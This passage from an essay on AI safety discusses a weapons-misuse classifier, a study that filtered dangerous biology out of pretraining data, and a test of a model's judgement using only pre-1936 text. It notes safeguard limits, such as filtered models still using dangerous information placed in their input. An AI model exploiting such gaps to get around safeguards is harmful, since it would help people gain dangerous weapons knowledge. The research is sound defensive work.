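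The NNSA kept the dangerous knowledge, and Anthropic learned only what suspicious conversations look like. That was enough to build a useful classifier. But the classifier detects a known subject, and nobody has shown that it could tell a working weapon design from a hopeless one. The NNSA would probably have had to share much more to make that possible.

#### A model that never learned

A developer can also keep dangerous knowledge out of the model itself. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers used a list of suspicious terms and a trained classifier to filter text about dangerous biology out of the training data, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The dangerous text was public, and the people who built the filters had to work with it to keep it out of the finished models.

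The filtered models did much worse on questions that stand in for dangerous biological knowledge, with no measurable loss in unrelated subjects. They also resisted learning that knowledge when the researchers retrained them on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text related to biological threats. The resistance lasted for up to 10,000 steps of retraining, whereas earlier methods, which train a finished model to forget or refuse, had typically failed after a few dozen. Keeping information out of a model is evidently much more reliable than removing it later.

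However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody put it in their input. This is a serious weakness in a public chatbot with a search tool, but it could be useful in a sealed judge. The model could read a dangerous idea in the enclave without having learned the subject, and a thief who stole the model would gain little. However, it might lack the background to assess what it read. If it had never learned how viruses spread between animals, the originator would have to supply that knowledge along with the idea, and could choose which parts to include.

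A developer could test a model's judgement without exposing anyone to a new danger by filtering its training text by date instead of subject. The developer could train the model only on text from before 1936, show it Szilard's patent and compare its verdict with what happened later. There may be too little text from that period to train a capable model, and even a very good one could only estimate the chance that some element would sustain a chain reaction. A single verdict would also be weak evidence about the model's judgement, so the developer would need to test it on many old ideas, including alarming ones that came to nothing.
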